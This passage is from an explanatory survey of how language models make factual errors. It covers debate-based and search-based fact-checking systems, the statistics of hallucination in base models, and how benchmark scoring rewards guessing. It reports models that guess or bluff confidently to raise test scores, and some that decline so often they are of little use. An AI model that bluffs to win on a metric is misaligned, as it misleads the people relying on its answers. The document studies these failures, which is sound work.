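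Ji used a language model to rewrite the three roles' prompts, but this did not remove most of the errors. Of 120 test examples, 49 were still wrong under every version of the prompts.

### When the decisive evidence is missing

A good fact-checker should decline to decide when the evidence doesn't settle the claim. Pavlíček and colleagues tested whether models do this by giving them packets containing only notes on other claims. The 9B judge still reached a verdict on 43 of the 300 claims, and the 27B judge on 21. The Tribunal reached a verdict on 38 with the 9B model in every role, and on 25 with a 27B auditor. Requiring quotations and an audit therefore made little difference by itself, while the more hesitant 27B model helped as either judge or auditor.

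One claim was that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals. The packet included a note about a different story that came from "a prank website called React 365". Both proposers quoted the note as evidence against the vegan claim, the 9B auditor agreed, and the Tribunal returned "refuted". The quotation was genuine, but the procedure had no way to detect that it was about a different story.

Between 63% and 81% of these verdicts still matched the correct label, depending on the method. Some of the notes may have been relevant by chance, and a model may have learned the answer in training. But a reader who sees a quotation attached to a verdict would expect the verdict to be based on it.

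### Systems that search during the debate

Researchers report larger gains from several systems that combine debate with search. In Tool-MAD (Jeong, Choi and colleagues, 2026), one debater searches a store of Wikipedia articles and the other searches the live web. They can rewrite their search queries after reading each other's answers. If they haven't agreed after three rounds, a judge decides.

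MAD-Fact (Ning, Lin and colleagues, 2025) fact-checks long texts. One agent splits the text into short claims. Three others, with roles such as critic and news author, search for evidence, discuss each claim over two rounds, and decide by majority.

*Beyond Detection* (Han, Ma and colleagues, AAAI 2026) presents ED2D, a system that labels news stories and claims as real or fake. Two teams of four agents debate through openings, rebuttals, free discussion and closings, drawing on Wikipedia, and a panel of judges scores them.

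None of the three matched the cost of the methods it was compared with:

| System | Main comparisons | Same evidence? | Same cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-MAD | One answer, one agent searching Wikipedia, and debates with no search or one search at the start | No | No |
| MAD-Fact | SAFE and FIRE, which check claims with a single searching model | No, each ran its own searches | No |
| ED2D | One answer, self-correction and a simpler debate, each with and without evidence | Roughly, through comparable searches | No |

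None of them included a vote among independent answers that used the same evidence, either. The most useful results therefore come from tests in which researchers removed part of a system and kept the rest.

Most of Tool-MAD's gain came from searching. Using GPT-4o-mini on four sets of 200 claims, the full system averaged 71.0%. Without search tools, the same debate averaged 51.8%, and a single answer from the model averaged 47.0%. Two debaters that shared one kind of search averaged about 63%, so using two different sources added roughly 8 points.

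Debate can also improve the search. When checking a claim about the baseball player Mel Ott, the agents first found only figures for single seasons. A rewritten query for his career total returned the figure, 1,860 runs batted in. But rewriting queries raised accuracy by only 1 to 2.5 points (2 points is four claims in 200) on three of the four sets, and not at all on the fourth.

One agent could also rewrite its own queries, and Jeong and colleagues did not test an agent with both kinds of search. Their single agent could search only Wikipedia and averaged 44.0%, below the model with no search, because it often retrieved irrelevant or incomplete documents. The live web search could also find the published fact-checks that many of the claims come from, and the researchers do not report blocking those pages.

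MAD-Fact gives better evidence that the exchange itself can help. The table shows approximate counts, calculated from the rates Ning and colleagues report for GPT-4o-mini on two collections. In the version without debate, each agent spoke only once before the vote.

| Version | BingCheck: false claims caught (of 42) | BingCheck: true claims rejected (of 100) | FacToolQA: false claims caught (of 56) | FacToolQA: true claims rejected (of 177) |
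|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 32 | 14 | 42 | 27 |
| Without different roles | 31 | 13 | 42 | 30 |
| Without debate | 30 | 22 | 37 | 27 |
| Without search | 22 | 17 | 27 | 28 |

Search mattered most for catching false claims. It caught 10 more false claims on one collection and 15 more on the other, while a second round of discussion caught 2 and 5 more. The second round also saved about 8 true claims from rejection on BingCheck. But it doubled the number of statements the agents made, and a vote among six agents might have done as well. Giving the agents different roles made almost no difference.

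MAD-Fact's lead over single-model checkers depends on the underlying model too. Ning and colleagues scored true and false claims separately using F1, which combines the share of claims of each type that a system finds with how often it is right when it applies that label. MAD-Fact had the best or tied for best score in 8 of 10 comparisons with GPT-4o-mini, but was ahead in only 6 with the stronger GPT-4o under the same debate rules. Using models from three different companies as the debaters slightly lowered accuracy on false claims, and the researchers noticed that these debaters misled each other more often.

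ED2D separates evidence from procedure most clearly, because Han and colleagues ran nearly every method both ways. These are averages over their three collections, in percent, all using GPT-4o:

| Method | Without evidence | With evidence |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 64.5 | 72.3 |
| One answer, reasoning step by step | 71.0 | 73.9 |
| Self-correction | 71.7 | 74.2 |
| Simple debate between two agents | 73.4 | 75.5 |
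| Full debate between two teams (ED2D when it has evidence) | 79.3 | 82.0 |

Evidence raised the score of the plain single answer by almost 8 points, but raised the other methods' scores by only 2 to 3. With evidence, the simple debate scored barely higher than self-correction. The full debate beat the simple one by about 6 points both with and without evidence, so most of ED2D's advantage comes from its procedure rather than its searches.

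That is a better result for debate than Pavlíček and colleagues found for roles, but it is still unclear whether the arguing caused the improvement. The full debate uses eight debaters and several judges, while the simple version uses two debaters and one judge, and judging the same transcript several times could raise accuracy by itself. RoBERTa, a much smaller model from 2019, averaged 78.8% after training on labeled examples, higher than every GPT-4o method except the two team debates.

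A persuasive transcript can also mislead readers when the verdict is wrong. Han and colleagues showed ED2D's debates to groups of 25 people. When the system had correctly rejected a false claim, readers were right 80.4% of the time, compared with 63.6% for people who saw only the claim. When it had accepted a false claim, readers were right 42.0% of the time, compared with 59.6% for people who saw only the claim. People who saw one of these mistaken debates together with a correct article by professional fact-checkers at Snopes were right 68.0% of the time, compared with 81.2% for people who saw only the article.

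### Products that combine several models

Companies have started to sell research tools that use more than one model. In Critique, a feature of the Researcher tool in Microsoft 365 Copilot, GPT drafts a report and Claude reviews it for structure, completeness, reputable sources and clear citations before the user receives it, according to Microsoft's support page. The feature launched on March 30, 2026 and runs by default when users leave model selection on automatic, according to Constellation Research's *Microsoft 365 Copilot’s Researcher agent goes multi-model* (2026).

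Another option, Model Council, sends the same question to GPT and Claude. Microsoft explains that it keeps both full reports and adds a summary. The AI search company Perplexity has a product with the same name. Castellano writes in the help article *What is Model Council?* that three models answer the question and another combines their answers, showing where they agree and differ.

As described, none of these is multi-agent debate. Critique is closer to the Tribunal's auditor, and the two councils are closer to asking several independent advisers. According to Thomson Reuters, Perplexity's council is mainly useful as a signal, with agreement between models indicating confidence. Disagreement is a good reason to check an answer, but agreement is a weaker reason to trust one, because the Qwen and Gemma judges often made the same mistake.

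Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork Now Available in the Frontier Program* reports that Researcher with Critique came first among the research systems evaluated on DRACO, a set of 100 complex research tasks. TestingCatalog reports that it led Perplexity's system running Claude Opus 4.6 by 13.88%.

That comparison is between two companies' whole products, which may differ in how they search and write as well as in whether a second model reviews the draft. DRACO scores completeness and objectivity as well as accuracy, so a higher total doesn't necessarily mean fewer false statements. To measure how the review affects accuracy, Microsoft would need to compare Claude reviewing GPT's draft with GPT reviewing its own, using the same sources and similar computation. It is unclear whether anyone has published such a test for these products.

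## Why training on text does not guarantee true statements

Debate, voting and search all try to correct errors in a model that developers have already trained. Many of those errors begin in the first stage of training, which produces a base model. A base model learns to match the distribution of its training text, so it should produce each kind of sentence about as often as the text does. Training looks for the distribution $\hat p$ that makes this loss as small as possible:

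$$\mathcal{L}(\hat p) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\left[-\log \hat p(x)\right]$$

Here $p$ is the distribution of the text and $x$ is a passage drawn from it. The loss doesn't depend on whether $x$ is true, so truth affects training only by influencing what the text says. If the text usually states a fact correctly, or follows a rule that separates true statements from false ones, a model that predicts the text well will usually be right too.

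Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, give the example of a post about a woman who ate a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday. A good predictor of text should treat posts like this as fairly likely, but a model that writes one without having read about the lunch will almost certainly get the details wrong.

No rule connects an arbitrary fact, such as what someone ate, to anything else in the text. A systematic fact, such as 572 being less than 120,523, follows from a rule that a model can learn and apply to pairs of numbers it has never seen. Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for models to get systematic facts wrong.

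Kalai and colleagues argue that a language model's errors come from training it to match text, however it produces its sentences. They reject the explanation that the errors come from writing one word at a time, which would mean a model goes wrong because, having begun "Adam Kalai was born on", it has to finish with a date. Any set of probabilities for whole passages can be rewritten as probabilities for each next word, so writing word by word does not itself explain the errors.

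### From judging statements to producing them

Kalai and colleagues relate errors in writing to errors in a simpler task, which is judging whether a statement is valid. They imagine a test in which half the statements come from the training text, which they assume contains no errors, and half are false statements picked at random. A base model can take this test without any further training. It marks a statement as valid if it gives the statement a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, where $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of plausible false statements. They prove that

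$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

- $\text{err}$ is the share of the model's own statements that are false.
- $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share of the test that the model marks wrongly ("iiv" stands for "is it valid").
- $|\mathcal{V}|$ is the number of plausible valid statements. The ratio $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$ is usually tiny, because there are many more ways to be wrong than right.
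- $\delta$ measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and the share of the text that those statements make up.

Suppose a model has never read a certain person's birthday and spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. Leaving aside the option of saying "I don't know", there is one valid statement and 364 false ones. Each date gets a probability of 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so the model marks every date as false. It is right about the false half of the test and wrong about the valid half, which makes $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ equal to 1/2. No statement is above the threshold, so $\delta$ is 0. The minimum error rate is therefore

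$$2 \times \tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{1}{364} - 0 \approx 99.7\%$$

and the model does in fact give the wrong date 364 times out of 365, which is also 99.7%.

The proof treats statements above and below the threshold separately. A false statement above the threshold makes up more than $1/|\mathcal{E}|$ of what the model writes but only $1/(2|\mathcal{E}|)$ of the test. It therefore adds at least twice as much to the errors in writing as to the errors in judging.

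Suppose that statements below the threshold make up 30% of the text. They are all valid, because the text is, and they make up 15% of the test. The model marks all of them wrongly. If the model is calibrated, 30% of its output also falls below the threshold. Valid statements can fill very little of that 30%, since there are only $|\mathcal{V}|$ of them and each gets a probability of at most $1/|\mathcal{E}|$. The rest must be false, so the errors in writing are again about twice the errors in judging.

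### Why calibration matters

Calibration usually refers to forecasts. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which the forecast was 30%. Similarly, a base model is well calibrated if statements appear in its output about as often as in its training text. Calibration as measured by $\delta$ is a weak requirement because it is checked at only one threshold.

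Training tends to make $\delta$ small. If the statements above the threshold made up too much or too little of the model's output, scaling all their probabilities down or up together would lower the loss. A model that has finished learning and is flexible enough to make this adjustment should therefore have no gap left. Real models seem to behave this way. OpenAI tested GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions and found that its probabilities closely matched its accuracy after the first stage of training, but less closely after later training.

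The inequality implies that a model must have a large $\delta$ to avoid errors on facts it has no way to learn. But a large $\delta$ does not make a model accurate. Suppose the text always gives the person's birthday and never contains "I don't know". A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors and has a $\delta$ of 1, the highest possible value. A model that always gives the same wrong date also has a $\delta$ of 1, even though every answer is an error.

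Kalai and Vempala define calibration over facts instead of words because calibration on words doesn't ensure sensible text. Trigram models, an older kind of language model that predicts each word from only the two before it, are naturally well calibrated word by word but write mostly gibberish.

### Facts that appear only once

In 1953 the statistician I. J. Good published a method, which goes back to Alan Turing, that can be used to estimate how often a model will face a question whose answer was not in its training text. Suppose a text mentions birthdays ten times: Albert Einstein's four times, Marie Curie's three times, and three other people's once each. If you remove one mention at random, there is a 3 in 10 chance that the rest of the text lacks that person's birthday, because three of the ten mentions are of birthdays that appear only once.

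A new question from the same source is like the mention that was taken out. The share of mentions that appear exactly once is therefore a good estimate of the chance that the next question concerns a birthday the text does not contain. Kalai and colleagues call this share the singleton rate:

$$\text{sr} = \frac{|\mathcal{S}|}{N}$$

$\mathcal{S}$ is the set of questions that the training data answer exactly once, and $N$ is the number of training examples.

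When a birthday is missing from the text, nothing the model has learned bears on it. The proof can therefore treat the right date as if someone drew it at random after training had ended. A calibrated model gives a date about as often as the text would have, and it is wrong 364 times out of 365. Its overall error rate should then be close to the singleton rate. With a probability of at least 99%,

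$$\text{err} \ge \text{sr} - \delta - \frac{2}{m} - \frac{6\ln N + 35}{\sqrt{N}}$$

where $m$ is the smallest number of possible wrong answers that any question has. Take a singleton rate of 20%, 100 million training examples, 364 wrong dates for each person and perfect calibration. The result is

$$0.200 - 0 - 0.0055 - 0.0146 \approx 0.180$$

so the model gives a wrong date at least 18% of the time. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can do about this well. A program that memorizes every date in the text and guesses at random otherwise would be wrong at most 20.1% of the time in this example. The guarantee needs a lot of data, however. With one million examples instead of 100 million, it falls from 18% to about 8%.

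These figures apply when people ask about each birthday as often as the training text mentions it. Someone who asks mostly about obscure people would get more wrong dates, and someone who asks about celebrities would get fewer.

The singleton rate differs widely between subjects. Country capitals appear so often that the rate is close to zero, and models rarely get them wrong. A private person's date of death may appear in only one obituary, and many details of town meetings appear only in the minutes. Kalai and Vempala suggest that perhaps half of all posts about people's lunches describe something mentioned nowhere else. If so, a calibrated model would invent about half the lunches it described.

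Collecting more text doesn't necessarily help, because the added text also contains new facts that appear only once. In many kinds of data, the share of items that appear exactly once stays roughly constant as the collection grows.

Kalai and Vempala's original result covered only text written without a prompt and did not allow for a model declining to answer. It also assumed that plausible statements missing from the training text are all equally, or almost equally, likely to be true. This assumption fails for people who eat the same lunch every day, because a model can learn the habit. Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that models might make fewer errors when trained on real text, where one document often contains several related facts, than in their simplified setting.

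Testing the prediction requires knowing what was in a model's training text, so outside researchers can rarely test it on a commercial model. Kalai and colleagues say that experiments by Miao and Kearns largely confirm the link between hallucination, the singleton rate and calibration.

### Errors with other causes

The singleton rate does not explain why models invent books and articles, one of the best-known kinds of hallucination, because publications tend to appear many times, on authors' web pages, in CVs and in other people's references. Kalai and colleagues suspect that the cause is the model itself, because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

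A model can also make errors because it is poorly suited to a task. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 each time. Other chatbots gave answers as high as 7. The word has one D, but models process text as tokens instead of letters, and this word is split into D, EEP, SEE and K. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, spelled out the word and counted correctly.

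Trigram models, which predict each word from the previous two, show the same problem more simply. "She lost it and was completely out of" should continue with "her mind", and "He lost it and was completely out of" with "his mind". Both openings end in "out of", so a trigram model makes the same prediction for each. If the two are equally common, it is wrong at least half the time, however much text it is trained on.

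Three more causes apply to any model:

- The training text contains falsehoods, such as conspiracy theories, and a base model may repeat them. Later training removes some of these errors.
- A prompt may differ from anything in the training text. Some models stumble when asked whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier.
- Some questions are too hard for any computer. If someone asks for the contents of a well-encrypted message without giving the key, the right response is "I don't know".

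As with arithmetic, debate may help with a miscounted letter, but not with a birthday that neither agent has read.

### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Developers don't have to keep a base model's calibration, and Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. Their counterexample is a program that answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does well-formed sums with a calculator, and responds "I don't know" to everything else. Kalai and Vempala also warn against taking their theorem as proof that hallucination is inevitable.

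The counterexample refutes the claim that every possible system must hallucinate. It is much less relevant to chatbots, because few people would want one that answered only a fixed list of questions. The practical problem is to build a model that covers as many subjects as ChatGPT and abstains whenever it would otherwise be wrong. No one has shown that this is possible, but the theorems about base models don't rule it out.

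Kalai and colleagues were responding in part to *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024), by Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli. That paper argues from computability theory, the study of what programs can and cannot compute. Such limits are real but matter less for a program that may decline to answer. In a 2025 paper, Suzuki, He and colleagues accept that hallucinations are inevitable but argue, in the words of its title, that they "can be made statistically negligible".

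Other theorists have found a trade-off between avoiding false statements and covering a subject fully. Kalai and colleagues summarize this work as showing that, for many kinds of language, a model that goes beyond its training text will either produce invalid statements or fail to produce all the valid ones. Abstaining is one way to avoid false statements by covering less.

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, make a stronger claim about Kalai and Vempala's framework, which is that giving up calibration is not enough to avoid hallucination. What matters is whether the model innovates, meaning that it gives some probability to statements that were not in its training text. Let $K$ be the largest possible number of true statements and $|U|$ the number of statements missing from the text. If a model innovates at all, then

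$$P(\text{the model hallucinates}) \ge 1 - \frac{K}{|U|}$$

With a million true statements and a billion missing ones, the probability is at least 99.9%. A second theorem implies that, in the same example, there is a 99% chance that at least 90% of the model's new statements are false. Neither result depends on the amount of training text, so adding more would not solve the problem for a model that keeps producing new statements. Within this framework, a model can avoid hallucination entirely only by never producing a new statement.

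That conclusion follows largely from how the framework defines truth. A statement counts as a fact if the source of the training text could have produced it, so a true sentence that could never appear in Wikipedia would count as a hallucination for a model trained on Wikipedia. The theorems also assume that all missing statements are equally likely to be facts, which excludes inference. The calculator in Kalai and colleagues' example can correctly compute sums that no one has written down, because it follows the rules of arithmetic.

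The same limitation applies to the experiments of Das and Srivastava, who trained very simple models on biographical records with fields such as name, date of birth and employer. Every new record the models produced was false, which is to be expected because nothing in one record helps to predict another.

Das and Srivastava also trained similar models on 2,350 customer reviews, and the share of new outputs closely tracked the share that judges rejected. But the judges decided only whether each text could be a review, not whether it was true. Das and Srivastava say it is unclear whether the pattern holds for modern language models. They also say that feedback on a model's output might reduce hallucination even if the model keeps producing new outputs.

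### Why scoring rewards guessing

Later training can reduce hallucination, but finished models still guess often. Kalai and colleagues blame the tests that developers use to compare models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model with even a 1% chance of being right gains, on average, by guessing. Developers use these scores to choose training data and methods, so they may select models that guess.

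One review of ten widely used benchmarks found that nine gave no credit for saying "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, grades replies to real users on a scale of 1 to 10. Its instructions suggest a 3 or 4 for a reply that doesn't help and a 5 or 6 for a fair one with factual errors, so an honest "I don't know" could score below a hallucination. Several benchmarks also use language models as graders, and these sometimes accept long wrong answers, which rewards bluffing.

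A second version of the paper appeared in *Nature* in April 2026. In it, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, compare two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions:

| Model | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | No answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6 | 76.8 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0 | 20.8 | 63.2 |

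In the table, o4-mini is more accurate than GPT-5-mini, but it gave almost four times as many wrong answers. A small penalty of more than about 0.08 points per wrong answer would put GPT-5-mini ahead. When the researchers told both models to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate, at 21.8% to 20.2%, so its lower accuracy in the table came from abstaining, not from knowing less.

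Search reduces the number of questions a model can't answer, but it doesn't change the incentive to guess. When a search finds nothing useful, guessing still has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance.

### A stated penalty for wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues propose that tests should penalize wrong answers and state the penalty in the question. Some human exams already do this, including India's engineering entrance exam and, in earlier years, the SAT. To make a model answer only when its chance of being right is above a threshold $t$, a test should give 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know", and deduct

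$$\frac{t}{1-t}$$

for a wrong one. If the model's chance of being right is $q$, its expected score from answering is

$$q - (1-q)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only when $q$ is greater than $t$. The table gives the expected score for a model that is 60% sure of its answer and one that is 80% sure.

| Threshold $t$ | Penalty | Expected score, 60% sure | Expected score, 80% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
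| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

At a threshold of 0.75, the model that is 60% sure should abstain, while the one that is 80% sure should answer. The first version of the paper gives the penalty at this threshold as 2, but the correct figure, which follows from the formula and appears in the *Nature* version, is 3. With a penalty of 2, a model would gain by answering whenever it was more than two-thirds sure.

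Stating the penalty for a wrong answer matters because the right amount of caution varies. A wrong guess about an acronym does little harm, while a wrong figure for an elevator's capacity could be dangerous. A model can lose points on a test with an unstated penalty just because its developer assumed a different one. When the question states the penalty, the same model can guess freely on one test and answer only when confident on another.

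### Testing the proposal

To see how scoring affects a developer's choices, Kalai and colleagues tried a simple way of reducing hallucinations on four models that now have successors. Each model answered a SimpleQA question twice and compared its two answers. If they were consistent, it gave the first, and otherwise it abstained.

Comparing two answers to the same question can expose guesses because, as Du and colleagues noticed in 2023, copies of a model tend to disagree when they are guessing. A model that picked birthdays evenly at random would give the same date twice only 0.3% of the time, so the comparison would catch nearly all of its guesses. Real models favor some wrong answers over others, and the comparison misses the wrong answers they repeat.

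Each pair in the table gives the figure for a single answer, then the figure with the check. The shares of wrong answers are calculated from the researchers' reported scores. The last column comes from a separate run in which the question included a scoring rule equivalent to a one-point penalty for wrong answers.

| Model | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | Score with stated penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 28 → 9 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
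| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 44 → 14 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 47 → 15 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 30 → 20 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check cut wrong answers by about a third for Claude and two-thirds for the others, but it lowered accuracy for all four, so a developer looking only at accuracy would reject it. It improved every score under the stated penalty.

This supports the claim that whether a useful method looks worthwhile can depend on the scoring rule. It is weaker evidence about the method itself, because the check requires two answers and a comparison, and the researchers did not equalize the amount of computation. Abstaining instead of voting also lowered accuracy by 3 to 13 points, because some of the withheld answers were right.

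Stating the penalty helped even without the check. With each wrong answer counted as minus one, Grok 4 scored 0.02 when the question didn't mention the scoring and 0.22 when it did. But the models were still much too confident. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by never answering. Telling a model the penalty for errors is therefore not enough if the model can't estimate, or doesn't act on, how likely it is to be wrong.

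### How much scoring explains

The scoring argument shows that developers have a reason to favor models that guess, but not how many hallucinations this causes. In a summary for general readers, Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. Researchers could test the effect directly by training the same base model twice, once with right-or-wrong scoring and once with penalties, and comparing the results. The experiment with the four finished models does not make this comparison.

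OpenAI's own practice also suggests that developers sometimes resist the incentive to maximize accuracy scores. The company released GPT-5-mini even though it abstained on most SimpleQA questions and so scored below o4-mini on accuracy. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models also rank a wrong answer below no answer, while accuracy scores treat the two as equal.

Another objection is that people rarely state a penalty when they ask a chatbot something. Kalai and colleagues concede that questions without a scoring rule are closer to real use. A model could learn to be careful when a question mentions penalties and keep guessing when it doesn't. They also acknowledge that sorting responses into right, wrong and "I don't know" leaves out hedged answers such as "I would guess" and the difference between small and serious mistakes.

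Some newer measures penalize errors. AA-Omniscience deducts points for wrong answers, and Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026, uses a net score of right answers minus wrong answers. Under this net score, a model benefits on average from answering whenever it is more than 50% sure, which is stricter than plain accuracy but still too lenient for medical or legal questions.

Both are additions to the usual tests, whereas Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to change. Their review used leaderboards from June 2025, and it is unclear how many of those benchmarks have since adopted penalties. Humanity's Last Exam, one of the tests they reviewed, reports how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. But a model could get a perfect result on that measure by answering every question wrongly and reporting 0% confidence for each.

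## How accuracy varies between models and within one model

Every base model makes errors, for the reasons above, but finished models differ greatly in how many they make. A single model can also make several times as many errors under some conditions as under others.

### Why larger models once did worse

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) found that larger models were less truthful. It tested models on 817 questions that some people would get wrong because of a common misconception. GPT-3 answered that coughing can help stop a heart attack and that cracking your knuckles a lot may give you arthritis. The best model tested, the largest GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthful answers, was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a person.

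Some errors are falsehoods that a model has learned from its training text, which Lin and colleagues call imitative falsehoods. Other errors come from learning too little. GPT-3, for example, multiplied 1,241 by 123 and got 14,812 instead of 152,643. A larger model should make fewer errors in multiplication but repeat more myths. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 replied "You smash a mirror", and the largest said you will have seven years of bad luck.

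Models from other families followed the same pattern. The largest GPT-Neo/J model was 17% less truthful than a model one-sixtieth its size. Larger models did better on questions that had the same wording but did not involve misconceptions, so the wording probably did not cause the pattern.

The test was harder for the largest GPT-3 model than for the others because Lin and colleagues tried their early questions on that model and dropped the ones it consistently got right. This process produced 437 of the test's 817 questions. But they did not select questions this way against GPT-Neo/J, whose larger models also did worse.

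The human score comes from only one person, who answered 250 of the questions with internet access. The models had to answer from memory, so the gap between 58% and 94% partly reflects this difference in access.

TruthfulQA counts an answer as truthful if it avoids saying anything false, so a model that always replied "No comment" would score 100% for truthfulness. Only 21% of the best model's answers were both true and informative, compared with 87% of the person's. Larger models were less truthful. They gave more informative answers and so had more chances to be wrong, but that can't be the whole explanation, because they also did worse on a multiple-choice version, where a model can't avoid the question.

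Lin and colleagues concluded that making models larger was less promising for improving truthfulness than training them to do something other than imitate web text. Developers now do a lot of this training, so the 2021 trend is a poor guide to current products.

### Accuracy, errors and abstention

A model can give fewer wrong answers because it knows more or because it declines to answer more often. *KGHaluBench* (2026) checks whether a model's response about a named entity fits a reference description. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B both passed this check on 38.8% of questions, but Llama was wrong on only 30.0%, compared with 58.7% for Gemma, because it declined to answer far more often.

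Suppose a model is right on a share $a$ of the questions, wrong on a share $e$, and declines the remaining share $d$. The hallucination rate in *AA-Omniscience* is then

$$\frac{e}{e+d}$$

Someone who has just received an answer may care more about how often the model is right when it answers:

$$\frac{a}{a+e}$$

The table adds SimpleQA results for two OpenAI models, from separate experiments by Kalai and colleagues. All figures are percentages, and the last two columns are calculated from the first three.

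| Model and test | Right | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate | Right when it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, KGHaluBench | 38.8 | 30.0 | 31.2 | 49 | 56 |
| Gemma 2 9B, KGHaluBench | 38.8 | 58.7 | 2.5 | 96 | 40 |
| GPT-5-mini, SimpleQA | 16.0 | 20.8 | 63.2 | 25 | 43 |
| GPT-5, SimpleQA | 49 | 44 | 7 | 86 | 53 |

GPT-5 got three times as many questions right as GPT-5-mini, but it also gave twice as many wrong answers. Its hallucination rate was more than three times as high, even though its answers were more likely to be right. Someone could reasonably prefer either model, depending on which single measure they used.

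Knowing more limits how many errors a model can make. A model that gets 67% of questions right, as Claude Fable 5.1 did on AA-Omniscience, can be wrong on at most 33%, even if it never declines to answer. A model that gets 16% right will be wrong on the other 84% unless it declines to answer some of them.

On KGHaluBench, GPT-oss-20B declined 55.9% of the questions, GPT-5-mini 49.7% and Claude Sonnet 4 49.4%. The KGHaluBench paper says that declining this often can severely limit a model's usefulness, and suggests that a model should at least explain where to find reliable information.

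### What developers report about newer models

Newer models generally make fewer factual errors than the ones they replace, sometimes far fewer. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Terra*, from October 2026, advertises "a significant step up on factuality" for a mid-priced model. *GPT-6.1 Terra发布，评论区：拉完了*, a Chinese trade report from TMTPost, puts the factual error rate at low reasoning effort at 16.7%, down from 53.6% for the previous version, GPT-5.6 Terra. It gives GPT-6.1 Terra's rate at the highest effort as 4.3%.

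At the same effort setting, the new model cut the error rate from 53.6% to 16.7%, about a third of the old model's rate. Raising the new model's effort cut the rate to 4.3%, about a quarter of the rate at the lower setting.

These results come from a deliberately difficult test that OpenAI built. Wheatley (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Terra for faster, better-performing AI agents*, describes a set of prompts designed to trick models, which is apparently the same test. The rates are weak evidence of how often Terra is wrong in ordinary use. TMTPost doesn't report how often the models declined to answer, so some of the improvement could come from extra caution.

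OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, from September 2026, reports that its larger model scored 4.2% on an internal fabrication test, against 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The test measures false statements a model makes about its own abilities, such as claiming to have a tool it doesn't have. This differs from what the Terra result measures, and a model could improve on the test without learning anything about the world.

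OpenAI's page also compares Astra with other companies' models on harder exams:

| Test (% correct) | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 96.0 | 93.7 | 93.7 | 92.6 | 94.6 |
| Expert questions with tools (Humanity's Last Exam) | 57.2 | 65.0 | 63.6 | 63.8 | not reported |
| Finding obscure facts on the web (BrowseComp) | 91.5 | not reported | 90.8 | 87.4 | 90.4 |

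More capable models answer more questions correctly. The small models in *M3MAD-Bench* averaged about 35% on GPQA with a single answer, and voting and debate added less than 3 points. The models in this table all score above 92% on GPQA Diamond, a subset of GPQA. But the test requires reasoning as well as recall, so knowledge doesn't explain the whole difference.

The accuracy ranking of the strongest models depends on the test. Astra leads on graduate-level science but trails all three Claude models on Humanity's Last Exam.

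Developers can also change the scores they publish. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, reported that OpenAI had changed several of Astra's scores since the announcement on September 3. Small differences between models on a launch page therefore deserve little weight.

### Errors in real conversations

Tests made of trick questions or obscure facts exaggerate how often people see errors. OpenAI has also measured errors in real ChatGPT conversations, with web browsing available. The table shows the results for four models from 2024 and 2025. The last column is an estimate based on the first and third.

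| Model | Incorrect claims (%) | Responses with a major incorrect claim (%) | Correct claims per response | Incorrect claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9 | 20.6 | 6.8 | 1.0 |
| o3 | 12.7 | 22.0 | 7.7 | 1.1 |
| GPT-5, answering directly | 9.6 | 11.6 | 5.9 | 0.6 |
| GPT-5, reasoning first | 4.5 | 4.8 | 7.2 | 0.3 |

A model may make fewer incorrect claims because it knows more or because it is more cautious, and counting its correct claims helps to distinguish the two. The reasoning version of GPT-5 made about 70% fewer incorrect claims per response than o3, an earlier reasoning model, but only 6% fewer correct ones, so it can't have improved just by saying less. The direct version of GPT-5 made 13% fewer correct claims than GPT-4o, so shorter or vaguer answers may explain some of its improvement.

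A low error rate per claim still adds up over a whole response. The reasoning version of GPT-5 made about 7.5 claims per response. If each had a 4.5% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the share of responses with at least one error would be

$$1 - 0.955^{7.5} \approx 29\%$$

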